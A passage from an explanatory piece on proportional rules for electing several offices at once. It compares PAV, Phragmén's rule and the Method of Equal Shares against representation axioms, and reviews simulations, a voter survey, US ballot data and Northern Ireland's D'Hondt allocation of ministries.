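The result is 3 to 2, as with PAV, and every office is filled. Chandak and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies PJR, including for groups that agree in only some offices. Because the rule is also fast, it disproves a 2021 conjecture by Bulteau, Hazon and their co-authors that no fast method could find an outcome satisfying even weak PJR.

Phragmén's rule fails weak EJR, however. Chandak and colleagues show this with ten voters and ten decisions, with the same three options each time. Three voters approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. Phragmén's rule alternates between a and b. The six voters who approve c agree in all ten decisions and have a claim to six, but each of them approves only five of the winners. The outcome still satisfies PJR, because at least one of the six approves the winner of every decision.

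### Comparing the rules

The table sets the results of Chandak and colleagues beside those for GreedyPAV and per-office counting.

| Rule | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-office counting | No | No | No | No |
| GreedyPAV | No | No | No | No |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

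A "no" means the rule fails in at least one possible election, not necessarily in all. Per-office counting fails whenever one bloc wins every office. GreedyPAV can fail a group that agrees on every office only when there are at least six offices and the ballots are carefully arranged.

PAV has an advantage here because it uses all the ballots at once. Elkind and co-authors proved that no rule can satisfy EJR if it has to settle each decision before seeing the later ballots. That restriction is unnecessary when voters fill all the offices on the same day.

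EJR is not obviously the right standard, however. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues show that it can rule out a committee in which every voter has a representative and every member represents the same number of voters. Their example also works for four offices with eight voters and the same ballots for each office. Voters 1 to 4 each approve a different candidate. Voters 5 to 8 also each approve a different one of those four candidates, and all of them approve a fifth. Electing each of the first four candidates to one office gives every voter exactly one winner. But voters 5 to 8 are half the electorate and agree in all four offices, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve two winners. PAV elects the fifth candidate to two offices, which leaves two of voters 1 to 4 without a winner they approve.

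This is why Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues proposed PJR, which accepts the even outcome. The choice between PJR and EJR depends on whether it matters more to give everyone a minister or to reflect the strength of a large, united group. In their view, EJR suits cases where a large group might otherwise withdraw, such as when research groups pool money for a seminar series.

Another advantage of PAV is Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other cabinet could please some voter more without pleasing another less. Phragmén's rule and the Method of Equal Shares can both choose outcomes that are not Pareto efficient. In an example from Chandak and colleagues with seven voters and seven decisions, both rules can give five voters five winners each and the other two voters one each. Another outcome gives those two voters two winners each and still gives the other five voters five each. *Finding Representative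 and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) reports that PAV is still the only known natural committee rule that combines Pareto efficiency with EJR+, a strengthened form of EJR.

### Groups that do not agree

EJR does nothing for voters who have little in common, and such voters may be the usual case. Skowron and Górecki cite evidence that cohesive groups are rare, and they prove a guarantee for every group. It applies when each office has two candidates and every voter approves exactly one of them. With m offices, any group V contains a member who approves more than

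(m/2)(|V|/n) − 1

of the winners, under both PAV and the Method of Equal Shares.

The guarantee has a factor of one half because members of a group may disagree. On a two-way question, at least half of any group is on the same side, but a rule cannot satisfy both sides. If the electorate splits into two opposed halves, an even-handed rule gives every voter their choice for half of the offices, so the guarantee could not be stronger by more than the constant.

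With twelve offices, the formula gives 1.28 for any 38 of 100 voters, so at least one of them approves two or more winners. If the 38 agreed in every office, EJR would guarantee them four winners. With five offices, the formula is below zero for any group smaller than 40% of the voters, so it guarantees nothing. PAV has a slightly stronger guarantee, under which the average member of a group V approves at least (|V|/n)(m + 1)/2 − 1 winners. With five offices, this is above zero for any group larger than a third of the voters.

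In this two-way setting, the Method of Equal Shares also leaves at most one office open. If two were open, the voters would together have enough money left to buy exactly two offices. For either office, one of the two sides would hold at least half of that money, enough to buy that office. The 62 to 38 example, with one open ministry, reaches this maximum.

When voters leave offices blank, PAV keeps its guarantee, but only for the offices in which every member of the group has voted. The Method of Equal Shares loses its guarantee, as the ten-office example showed. Skowron and Górecki fix the method with an auction in which a group can take over an office by offering a higher price, and the previous buyers get their money back.

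The auction and PAV apply different standards of proportionality. Suppose two equally large groups fill eight offices. One group votes in all eight, while the other votes in only four and opposes the first group in each. Because the first group already has the four uncontested offices, PAV gives the second group all four contested ones, so that each group approves four winners. The auction divides only the contested offices, giving two to each group, so the first group wins six in all.

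### Why one winner per office is an easy constraint

Step 1 of the EJR proof assumes that the group's candidate can replace a single winner and leave a valid cabinet. In *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023) worked out exactly when this kind of argument succeeds. They describe an election by the sets of candidates that may win together, where every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. The constraints form a matroid if they have the exchange property, which means that whenever X and Y are permitted sets and Y is larger, some member of Y outside X can be added to X to form another permitted set.

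Elections for several offices have this property. A permitted set contains at most one candidate per office, so if Y has more candidates than X, Y fills some office that X leaves open, and Y's candidate for that office can join X. Committees of a fixed size also have the property, as do committees with quotas for separate categories of candidates.

Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV satisfies EJR in every election whose constraints form a matroid. Under any other constraints, PAV fails even their basic version of EJR for some set of ballots. They prove a matching result for Phragmén's rule. So PAV's guarantee still holds when a council of several seats is elected alongside the ministers, but it can fail if a rule links the offices, for example by barring one party from holding both health and finance.

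An outcome that satisfies the basic version exists under any constraints, even where PAV does not find it. The general theory also has a version of full justified representation, a stronger guarantee that does not require every member of a group to share the same candidates. Chandak and colleagues left open how far full justified representation and EJR+ extend to a sequence of decisions. Teh's 2026 paper takes up this question for full justified representation.

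### What the guarantees cost to compute

Finding the cabinet that PAV selects is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In their study of American county elections, Chandak and colleagues left out voting districts with more than 10,000 voters because the PAV computation did not finish in a reasonable time.

The guarantee also holds for a shortcut that starts with any cabinet and keeps changing one office at a time while a change can raise the PAV score by at least n/k². The proof above still applies, because if a group's claim goes unmet, the average swap raises the score by at least n/p², which is never less than n/k². The procedure must end because the score cannot exceed n(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k). It takes at most 57 changes with five offices and 446 with twelve, however many people vote.

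The shortcut can give a minority fewer offices than full PAV does. With 100 voters and five offices, the procedure makes a change only if it adds at least 4 points. Starting from the Green sweep, the first change gives Orange a ministry and adds 25.6 points. A second would add only 3.5, so the procedure stops with four offices for Green and one for Orange. That result satisfies EJR, but full PAV would have given Orange a second ministry. A lower threshold would do the same but make the computation longer.

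Weaker guarantees take less computation. Phragmén's rule and the Method of Equal Shares are both quick to compute, and Aziz and Lee have a method for weak JR that is simple enough to do by hand. It repeatedly finds the candidate for an open office with the most support among voters who approve no winner so far, and elects that candidate if the support is at least n/k. Any offices still open at the end can be filled in any way. In the example, this method gives one ministry to Green and one to Orange, leaving three open.

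According to Chandak and colleagues, Elkind and co-authors showed that a quick general test of whether an outcome satisfies a guarantee is unlikely to exist for any of the guarantees here, including the weak forms, except weak JR when every office has only two candidates. The number of possible groups doubles with each additional voter, and a violation could involve any of them. An election authority therefore can't just publish a result and invite people to test it for EJR. It has to use a rule that has been proven to satisfy EJR and show that it followed the rule.

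## What do the simulations and the voter survey show?

There is no proof that GreedyPAV protects every large, united group when there are six or more offices. The case for it rests partly on simulated elections and a survey of Israeli voters. Other experiments, some using the ballots of real American voters, compare per-office counting with several joint rules, but none of them tests GreedyPAV.

### Elections with random ballots

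In the 2020 version of their paper, Shapiro and Talmon used simulated elections to check whether GreedyPAV satisfied weak justified representation (JR). With n voters and k offices, weak JR requires that if n/k voters all approve a common candidate in every office, at least one of them approves a winner. Each simulated election had 30 voters and ten offices with ten candidates each, so the requirement applied to any three voters who agreed on a candidate in all ten offices. Each voter approved each candidate with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the setting. GreedyPAV satisfied weak JR in all 1,000 random elections at each setting.

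Passing the test is informative only if some group of voters has a claim, and very probably none did. When each voter approves each candidate with probability 0.25, three given voters all approve a given candidate one time in 64. They all approve at least one of the ten candidates for an office with probability 1 − (63/64)^10, or about 0.146, and they do so for all ten offices with probability 0.146^10, or about 4 in a billion. There are 4,060 ways to pick three of the 30 voters, so the expected number of groups with a claim is about 0.02 across all 1,000 elections.

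| Approval probability | Three given voters share a candidate in one office | They do so in all ten offices | Groups of three with a claim, per election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.6% | 0.0000004% | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 4.7% | about 190 |
| 0.75 | 99.6% | 95.9% | about 3,900 |

At the higher approval probabilities, many groups have claims, but almost any method would satisfy them. Suppose officials ignored the ballots and drew the ten winners by lot. At an approval probability of 0.5, the chance that three given voters would all disapprove of all ten winners is 0.5^30, about one in a billion. Across 4,060 groups and 1,000 elections, the chance of even one failure would be about 0.4%. Per-office counting is even less likely to fail, because it elects candidates whom about 19 of the 30 voters approve. It would have passed too, though the 2020 paper doesn't report testing it on the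 same ballots.

Random ballots also leave out the problem that joint counting is meant to solve. Voters who mark names independently don't form blocs, so no fixed majority can win every office. Even with an approval probability of 0.25, the winner of an office has about 11 approvals under per-office counting, and a given voter has only about a 1% chance of approving none of the ten winners.

Shapiro and Talmon's other simulation had 27 voters and nine offices with nine candidates each. They planted a group of three voters who agreed, so this time the test always applied, and GreedyPAV again passed in all 1,000 elections. How hard this test was depends on the other 24 voters. If they approve each candidate with a probability of 0.25, and the three approve only their shared candidates, a shared candidate averages nine approvals. That is about as many as the strongest of the eight rivals gets,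 and the shared candidate wins outright in about 40% of offices. The group would win none of the nine offices outright only about 1% of the time (0.6^9), so per-office counting would pass in about 99% of these elections.

The test is much harder if the other 24 voters all agree. Per-office counting then gives the 24 all nine offices, each by 24 to 3. Under GreedyPAV, their candidate for the last office has a total of 24/9, or 2.67, and the group of three wins it with 3. One such election shows the difference between the two methods better than thousands of random ones.

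GreedyPAV satisfied weak JR in every random election, but it does not always do so. It fails in the 108-voter election that pref.tools, a website that computes the results of voting rules, lists as the minimal committee example. Random ballots from 27 or 30 people are unlikely to produce anything so finely balanced. Shapiro and Talmon present their simulations as a demonstration that joint counting overcomes the neglect of minorities. GreedyPAV's exact match with the D'Hondt method when voters form separate blocs is better evidence for this, and it can be shown without simulation.

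### The Israeli survey

Lashover and colleagues, four computer science students at Ariel University, used an internet panel to survey a representative sample of 500 eligible voters in the run-up to an Israeli election in 2022. The survey had two parts, and the votes were counted between them.

In the first part, the students explained that coalition agreements determine who becomes a minister in Israel, and that this does not directly represent all voters. They then described an alternative, in which the people elect the ministers directly and every group gets proportional representation, and asked which system was better. Respondents then made their choices for the 12 ministries, each of which had four candidates, including the current minister. The students picked the other candidates in consultation with politicians and members of regional councils, and gave each party candidates in proportion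 to its standing in the polls. A party polling at 30 of the 120 seats in parliament got 12 of the 48 names.

The students ran GreedyPAV on the answers and showed respondents the resulting government. They asked how satisfied respondents were with it, then repeated the question about the two systems.

| Which system is better? | Before seeing the result | After seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed one | 58% | 54% |
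| The current one | 22% | 25% |
| No difference | 20% | 21% |

Support for the proposal fell by four points, a net loss of about 20 people if all 500 answered. The same people answered both times, so the drop would not be statistically significant if more than about 104 of them switched to or from preferring the proposal. Most respondents still preferred the proposal after seeing what it produced.

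Respondents were less pleased with the government itself. About 33% were satisfied, 24% were indifferent and 43% were not satisfied. Lashover and colleagues conclude that most respondents were satisfied or indifferent, but two-thirds were indifferent or dissatisfied. The wording probably also favored the proposal, because the students told respondents that the distribution of ministries was fair and proportional before asking them to rate it.

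The survey cannot show whether joint counting helped, because it compared GreedyPAV only with the coalition system. The proposal combined direct election of ministers with a proportional count. Someone who wanted to vote directly for the health minister would have preferred it even if the students had counted each ministry separately. Running a per-office count on the same answers, and showing the resulting government to a random half of the respondents, would have separated the two changes without a larger sample. The paper also does not report how many of their own choices each respondent saw elected, which is the most direct measure of whether the count shared out the ministries.

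Voters chose only one candidate per ministry, which made the test less suitable for GreedyPAV, a rule Shapiro and Talmon designed for approval ballots. A party that expected ten seats in parliament had only four candidates, so its supporters had to choose someone from another party in at least eight ministries. If they chose different candidates there, they agreed in only four ministries, and even full JR would protect them only if they made up a quarter of the electorate. On approval ballots, they could have marked every acceptable candidate from allied parties and perhaps agreed in more ministries.

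Lashover and colleagues also compared a religious majority with a minority. They report that Jewish respondents made up 81.7% of the sample and everyone else 19.3%. These figures add up to 101%, so at least one is wrong. The error hardly matters, because combining the group results below with a minority share of either 18.3% or 19.3% reproduces the overall results to within about half a point.

| Respondents | Satisfied | Indifferent | Not satisfied |
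|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| Others | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| All | 33% | 24% | 43% |

The students find the two groups similarly satisfied and take this as a sign of a fair distribution, but the groups are similar only if indifferent respondents count as satisfied (58% and 55%). Without them, the satisfied share was twice as high among Jewish respondents, and with more than 90 people in the smaller group, a gap of 19 points is too large to be chance. The gap doesn't prove that the count was unfair either, because the students defined the groups by religion rather than by how people voted, and someone may dislike a government for reasons unrelated to their group's share of it.

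In written comments, many dissatisfied respondents said they objected to just one or two ministers whose views were opposed to theirs. One liked almost all of the government but chose the lowest rating because of a single minister. Lashover and colleagues reply that any proportional government will include people whom some voters oppose. But the guarantees and the PAV score count only the winners a voter approves, so a voter who is indifferent to a winner counts the same as one who detests that person. If these comments are typical, the number of approved winners poorly predicts how people will feel about a shared cabinet.

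### How to measure an even result

The largest set of experiments is in the journal version of the study of repeated decisions by Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026). They ran seven rules on the same ballots. These included per-office counting, which they call Approval Voting, as well as PAV, the Method of Equal Shares and Phragmén's sequential rule. Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, which come from Lackner's work on repeated voting, give more weight to voters who have done badly so far. Under Round Robin, voters take turns making a decision alone.

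They scored every outcome in three ways:

- the average share of the winners that voters approve;
- the share approved by the voter at the 25th percentile, who does worse than about three-quarters of the electorate;
- the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two voters divided by twice the average number of winners approved. It is 0 when everyone approves equally many winners.

The five ministries show how these measures behave with 62 Green and 38 Orange voters.

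| Cabinet | Average share approved | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Green ministers | 62% | 0% | 0.38 |
| Three Green, two Orange | 52.4% | 40% | 0.09 |

Chandak and colleagues did not use the share of the worst-off voter, because it was often zero.

### Simulated groups

In the simulated elections, voters and candidates are points in a square. The voters form clusters and stay in place for all 50 decisions, while each decision has a new set of 20 candidates scattered across the whole square. Each voter approves every candidate up to 1.5 times as far away as the nearest one, which comes to about two candidates. Unlike random ballots, these ballots come from groups of voters with shared preferences, so a majority can keep winning.

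The table gives average results over 1,000 runs with 20 voters. The first figure in each cell is for per-office counting and the second for PAV.

| Clusters of voters | Average share approved | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% and 33% | 49%, 44% | 1%, 25% | 0.41, 0.20 |
| 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% | 30%, 27% | 3%, 18% | 0.54, 0.17 |
| 80% and 20% | 71%, 63% | 13%, 28% | 0.25, 0.17 |
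| 60% and 40%, close together | 54%, 52% | 21%, 29% | 0.27, 0.19 |

With clusters of 67% and 33%, the larger cluster wins nearly every office under per-office counting, and the voter at the 25th percentile approves about 1% of the winners. Under PAV this share rises to a quarter, while the average falls by five points. With four clusters no group has a majority, but per-office counting still produces the most unequal result in the table because the largest cluster usually beats each of the others.

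When the clusters are 80% and 20% of voters, the 25th percentile is a poor measure of how the minority fares. If the minority voters are the worst off, the voter at that percentile is one of the worse-off members of the majority.

PAV changes outcomes less when the groups already overlap, because many voters approve candidates on both sides. Chandak and colleagues repeated the simulations with 50 voters, 40 candidates per decision and a wider circle of approval, so that the average voter approved 7.5 candidates. For the two clusters that are close together, PAV and per-office counting both averaged 67%. PAV raised the 25th percentile only from 36% to 39% and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.19 to 0.17.

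The joint rules differed much less from one another than from per-office counting. For the clusters of 67% and 33%, their Gini coefficients were all between 0.19 and 0.22. Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus satisfy none of the guarantees, but their results were about as even as PAV's. In the last row of the table they were more even, at 0.14. The simulations therefore support joint counting in general, but they don't show that a rule with a stronger guarantee gives ordinary electorates a more even result.

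Each run also had 50 decisions, so a group with a tenth of the voters could expect five of them. With five offices, the same group could expect only half an office. The results are therefore a better guide to a long series of votes than to a small cabinet.

### American ballots

Chandak and colleagues collected anonymized ballot records from 15 counties in California and Colorado for 2020 and 2022. Each record shows how one person voted across the whole ballot, including federal, state and local offices and yes/no measures. Where a board had several open seats, they treated the contest as electing one person and each mark as an approval. They applied each rule separately to every voting district and report the 2022 results for Shasta County (41 districts) and 14 Colorado counties (169 districts).

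| Rule | Shasta: average | Shasta: 25th percentile | Shasta: Gini | Colorado: average | Colorado: 25th percentile | Colorado: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-office counting | 60% | 25% | 0.22 | 58% | 24% | 0.24 |
| PAV | 58% | 34% | 0.16 | 57% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 57% | 31% | 0.18 | 55% | 28% | 0.21 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 55% | 34% | 0.14 | 54% | 30% | 0.17 |
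| Round Robin | 50% | 33% | 0.14 | 51% | 28% | 0.17 |

With 32 contests in an average Shasta district, the voter at the 25th percentile approved about eight of the winners under per-office counting and about 11 under PAV. The average voter approved about half a winner fewer under PAV. This is the strongest empirical evidence for counting contests together, because it comes from real voters and the gain for the less satisfied was much larger than the average loss.

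The experiment treats each district, with about 1,700 voters in Shasta County, as though it chose its own governor and attorney general. A statewide joint count would combine districts with different majorities, so the losing side in one district might be the winning side overall. The result could be more even or less even than the district average. The voters also expected separate counts when they filled in their ballots, and might have marked them differently for a joint one.

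Some of the inequality may not come from blocs. A voter who leaves a contest blank approves no winner there, so people who skip much of a long ballot have low scores under every rule. The data do not show how many of the voters around the 25th percentile supported losing candidates and how many skipped contests.

Round Robin shows the limits of the Gini coefficient. In a typical Shasta district, it lets 32 of about 1,700 people each decide one contest alone, yet its results are slightly more even than PAV's. If the 32 are a fair sample, each bloc decides roughly its proportional share of the contests. But a voter acting alone may pick an option that few others like, which is why the average falls to 50%. Few people would accept such a system, so evenness can't be the only test.

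Chandak and colleagues call for much more analysis of the political data. For electing ministers, the obvious next step would be to run GreedyPAV on the same records, with the ballot restricted to the executive offices and whole states counted at once.

### Countries as voters

The third experiment replaces human voters with statistical models of their preferences. It uses the Moral Machine, an online survey that asks what a self-driving car should do when staying in its lane would hurt one group and swerving would hurt another. Some researchers have proposed "virtual democracy", in which a computer learns each person's preferences from past answers and votes for that person in new cases. The usual method averages the learned models into one, and Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that this gives minority views too little weight.

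Each respondent had compared only 13 pairs, too few to train a reliable individual model, so Chandak and colleagues trained one model for each of 197 countries. They also trained a combined model on 100 answers from every country. In a series of 100 decisions, the country models served as the voters, each approving the options it scored highest. For comparison, the combined model picked the single option it scored highest in each decision.

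When the options were a random sample, the countries mostly agreed, and every rule except Round Robin averaged at least 77% in all four versions of the test. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the 500 of the 240,000 options that the countries ranked most differently. The results below are for 100 of these options per decision and one approval per country.

| Method | Average share approved | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
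|---|---|---|---|
| Per-office counting | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| Combined model | 83% | 36% | 0.17 |
| PAV | 76% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 75% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 74% | 37% | 0.15 |

The joint rules' Gini coefficients are lower by only 0.01 or 0.02, though Chandak and colleagues call them "much smaller". When each country approved two of 50 options, PAV and per-office counting both had a coefficient of 0.13. Here PAV raised the 25th percentile by three points and lowered the average by seven, whereas in Shasta County it raised the 25th percentile by nine points and lowered the average by two. So this experiment adds little to the case for joint counting.

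This test suggests that the combined model behaves like a majority vote. It made the same choice as the majority vote in 87% of the decisions and the same choice as PAV in 76%. It mostly reproduced the most popular choice, even though training on equally many answers from each country might have been expected to blend their views in proportion.

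## What does the majority give up, and who gets which office?

When officials count the ballots for all five ministries jointly, each of the 62 Green voters approves three winners, down from five under separate counts, and each Orange voter approves two instead of none. The winners' total approvals fall from 310 to 262, or by 15.5%.

A Green voter could object more forcefully than these totals suggest. The education post went to a candidate with 38 supporters over one with 62. A councillor is one voice among many, but an education minister runs the schools for everybody, including the 62 who chose someone else. Green voters never agreed to give up education in return for finance, because the ballot offered no such exchange. If a country elected only an education minister, few people would defend giving the post to the runner-up, and it isn't obvious why the results for finance and justice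 should change that.

With two blocs and an odd number of offices, the majority always holds most of the offices under the D'Hondt method, because any bloc with more than half the votes wins at least (k + 1)/2 of the k offices. With an even number, each bloc can win half. If 51 voters face 49 over twelve offices, each side wins six, and the larger side would need more than 7/13 of the votes (53.8%) to win a seventh. A country with two blocs can prevent an even split by having an odd number of ministries.

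Another reply is that, with separate counts, officials could throw away all 38 Orange ballots and the same five ministers would win. If the same 38 people face the same 62 at every election, they pay for a government that their votes never affect.

How much the two Orange ministers matter depends on how the government makes decisions. If the whole cabinet votes on everything, the three Green ministers outvote the two Orange ones every time, so the majority gives up little and the minority gains little beyond information and a hearing. If ministers run their departments alone, control of two departments passes from Green voters to Orange voters. The two replies therefore weaken each other, because the more control the majority keeps, the less influence the minority gains.

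### Should a government be proportional at all?

Thiele, who invented the rule behind GreedyPAV, did not want its proportional weights used to elect governing bodies. The economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), arguing that elections exist to produce a government, so power should go to the team with the most support. He warned that proportional representation could prevent effective government. John Stuart Mill wanted proportional representation in parliament, but argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that the people should not elect executive officers at all.

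The economist W. Arthur Lewis took the opposite view in *Politics in West Africa* (1965). He argued that in countries divided into lasting ethnic or regional blocs, majority rule shuts the losers out of decisions, and he recommended coalition governments. The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed a general theory of such power-sharing. In *Patterns of Democracy* (1999), he accepted that excluding the minority can be compatible with democracy if the parties take turns in office or differ little in policy.

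Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the same people keep losing. By Lijphart's test, the case for sharing offices was strong in Burke County, where no Black candidate had ever won a commission seat. It is weaker in Texas, where the losing party eventually won every statewide office on the ballot, although that took more than thirty years.

Schumpeter's concern about effective government still applies where a minority is permanent. Ministers must agree on one budget, and a counting rule can put people in the same cabinet without giving them any reason to cooperate. The Swiss parties share seats by a custom they could abandon, so each has some reason to keep the others satisfied. A rule that guarantees the seats removes part of that incentive.

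### How large can the loss be?

With two blocs, a majority that is a share m of the voters and l of the k offices going to the minority, the total number of approvals falls by

l(2m − 1)/(km).

If the minority gets exactly its proportional share of offices, the loss is 3 − 2m − 1/m, which peaks at 17.2% when the majority has about 71% of the voters. The loss is small for narrow majorities, because the two sides are almost the same size, and for very large ones, because the minority is entitled to so few offices. Rounding can raise the figure. With five offices, a minority of just over a third wins two of them, and the total falls by nearly 20%. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) gives a committee example with two seats, in which three voters share two favourites and two voters have another. PAV gives every voter one representative, for a total of 5, where the maximum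 is 6.

A proportional guarantee can require the majority to give up less than PAV does. With 62 Green and 38 Orange voters, extended justified representation (EJR) requires only one Orange minister, so half of Green's loss comes from choosing PAV.

Teh's 2026 paper on the price of proportional representation studies the worst case of this price, which is the largest possible total divided by the largest total among outcomes that satisfy a guarantee. Teh finds that the price of justified representation (JR) approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows large compared with the number of voters. For PJR and EJR, the price can still grow with the square root of the number of voters, even when there are several decisions per voter. The 62 to 38 electorate shows a mild version of the same contrast.

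| Offices | Orange ministers JR requires | Fall in total | Orange ministers EJR requires | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 7.7% | 1 | 7.7% |
| 12 | 1 | 3.2% | 4 | 12.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.6% | 22 | 14.2% |

Teh's model fits an election for several offices, but its bounds assume at least as many rounds as voters, and no country has that many offices. The bounds still apply in part, because a bloc of people with identical ballots behaves like a single voter. Suppose 900 voters form nine blocs of 100 and fill nine offices. Three blocs support the same candidates, and each of the other six has its own. Under separate counts, the 300 allied voters win every office, for a total of 2,700 approvals. Under JR, each of the other six blocs gets one office and the allies get three, for a total of 6 × 100 + 3 × 300 = 1,500. The ratio of the two totals is 1.8, exactly Teh's worst case for nine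 voters and nine rounds.

That is a fall of 44%, but the 300 voters who lose offices are a third of the electorate, not a majority. The 600 who gain offices had previously elected nobody. Very large losses occur only when there are many small groups with nothing in common, so they are a poor argument for the rights of a 62% majority.

Two other results concern committees. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (2026) shows that k-seat committees that are stable under PAV keep at least 2/√k − 2/k of the largest possible total, or about 49% for five seats. This bound does not automatically carry over to separate offices, because a candidate for health can replace only the health minister. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) points out that JR can force a committee to include the candidate of every one-voter party. That argument does carry over, since it is the nine-bloc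 example with single voters in place of blocs. The same paper shows that the loss can be far greater when candidates differ in quality, but approval ballots do not record quality.

### Giving offices different weights

All these totals count every office equally, and approval ballots don't let voters indicate that finance matters more to them than transport. Power can therefore be divided unfairly even when each group gets its fair share of offices.

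A law could give each office a weight. Suppose health and finance count 3 each, education 2, and justice and transport 1 each, for a total of 10. Phragmén's sequential rule can add each office's weight to the running total of the winner's supporters, so a health minister adds three times as much as a transport minister. Officials fill the offices in the order below, and the side with the lower running total per voter wins each one, as before.

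| Ministry | Weight | Winner at equal prices | Winner at weighted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 3 | Green | Green |
| Education | 2 | Orange | Orange |
| Finance | 3 | Green | Green |
| Justice | 1 | Green | Orange |
| Transport | 1 | Orange | Orange |

The counts with weighted and equal prices first differ at justice. With weighted prices, if a weight of 1 costs 100 coins, Green has already spent 600 coins on health and finance, and justice would bring that to 700, or 11.3 per Green voter. Orange has spent 200 on education, and justice would bring that to 300, or 7.9 per Orange voter, so Orange gets justice. Across all the offices, weighted prices give Green 6 of the 10 points and Orange 4, close to their proportional shares of 6.2 and 3.8. Equal prices give Green 7 and Orange 3.

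But Green now has only two of the five ministers. If the cabinet decides by a show of hands, 38% of the voters control it. A country that weighted its offices would also have to weight the ministers' votes, or let them run their departments independently.

Choosing the weights is difficult too. Weighting departments by budget would underrate a finance ministry, which spends little itself but influences what every other ministry spends. In *The Missing Piece* (2005), James Druckman and Paul Warwick asked experts to score the importance of ministries in Western European governments. Scores like these could serve as official weights, but they would be the same for everyone, even though voters do not all care about the same offices.

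### Letting voters value the offices themselves

In the model that Conitzer and colleagues study, each participant assigns their own number to every alternative. Suppose each voter divides ten points among the ministries and gives none to the other side's candidates.

| Ministry | Green voter's points for a Green minister | Orange voter's points for an Orange minister |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4 | 2 |
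| Health | 3 | 1 |
| Education | 1 | 4 |
| Justice | 1 | 1 |
| Transport | 1 | 2 |

One method, maximum Nash welfare, multiplies all participants' point totals and chooses the outcome with the largest product. A very low total shrinks the product sharply, so the method avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing. Here it gives education and transport to Orange and the other offices to Green. Each Green voter gets 8 points out of 10, compared with a proportional share of 6.2, and each Orange voter gets 6, compared with 3.8.

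The points add up to 724, compared with 620 for a Green sweep. Sharing the offices raises the total here because Orange voters care about education much more than Green voters do. The approval count, which valued every ministry equally, showed a loss for the same kind of cabinet. If Orange voters valued the offices exactly as Green voters do, maximum Nash welfare would give them offices worth 4 points, and the total would drop to 524, again 15.5% below the sweep.

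Round robin is simpler. In this version, participants take turns choosing an open office and deciding who fills it. With 100 voters and five offices, 95 voters would never get a turn, so it makes more sense to treat the two sides as the participants. If Green goes first, it takes finance, Orange takes education, Green takes health, Orange takes transport and Green takes justice, which gives the same 8 to 6 result. If Orange goes first, both sides get 7.

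Conitzer and colleagues prove that round robin always satisfies proportionality up to one issue, which means that, for each participant, changing one decision would be enough to give that participant a fair share. A Green sweep meets this standard when all 100 voters count as participants, but not when the participants are two sides with equal claims. Each side is then owed 5 of its 10 points, and changing education would give Orange only 4.

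However, round robin can miss a compromise. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people decide two issues. On each issue, one option is worth 1 to one person and nothing to the other, and a second option is worth 2/3 to both. Each person picks their own favourite on their turn and ends up with a total of 1, but choosing both compromises would have given each 4/3. Maximum Nash welfare selects the compromises, and Conitzer and colleagues prove that its outcome is always Pareto efficient and proportional up to one issue. That outcome can be hard to compute, though, as can PAV's best cabinet.

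Maximum Nash welfare has a more serious problem in a public election. If anyone's total is zero, the whole product is zero, so the method first gives something to as many people as possible. Suppose 99 voters support Green and one supports only Violet candidates. If Green won all five ministries, the Violet voter's total would be zero, so the method gives Violet one ministry. PAV would give Green all five, because a fifth Green minister adds 99/5, or 19.8, to the PAV score, while a Violet minister would add only 1.

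Rules that combine numerical ballots with guarantees for groups are recent. Skowron (2026), in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, notes that PAV can lose its proportional guarantees when applied to numbers in the most natural way. Skowron's own rules cover decisions on several separate issues, including elections for several offices. Voters earn imaginary money steadily, as under Phragmén's rule, but they may save it if they will soon be able to afford a candidate they value more. Skowron also describes an intermediate approach that needs only approval ballots. In votes on public budgets, researchers usually assume that a voter values an approved project at its cost, and an approved candidate could similarly be valued at the official weight of the office.

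### Northern Ireland: parties choose in turn

Northern Ireland divides most of its ministries among parties by something like a round robin, in which parties with more seats in the elected 90-member Assembly at Stormont get more turns. Its government, the Executive, dates from the 1998 peace agreement between nationalists, who mostly want to join the Republic of Ireland, and unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom.

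The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* uses the D'Hondt method to set the order in which parties choose ministries, with each party's figure based on its Assembly seats instead of its votes. At each turn, the party with the highest figure picks any open ministry and names one of its Assembly members to run it.

The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) record the choices made on February 3, 2024, when the Executive returned after a two-year absence. The figures are calculated from the seats won in the 2022 election.

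| Turn | Party | Figure | Ministry chosen | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sinn Féin (nationalist) | 27 | Economy | Conor Murphy |
| 2 | Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) | 25 | Education | Paul Givan |
| 3 | Sinn Féin | 13.5 | Finance | Caoimhe Archibald |
| 4 | DUP | 12.5 | Communities | Gordon Lyons |
| 5 | Ulster Unionist Party | 9 | Health | Robin Swann |
| 6 | Sinn Féin | 9 | Infrastructure | John O'Dowd |
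| 7 | Alliance (neither) | 8.5 | Agriculture, environment and rural affairs | Andrew Muir |

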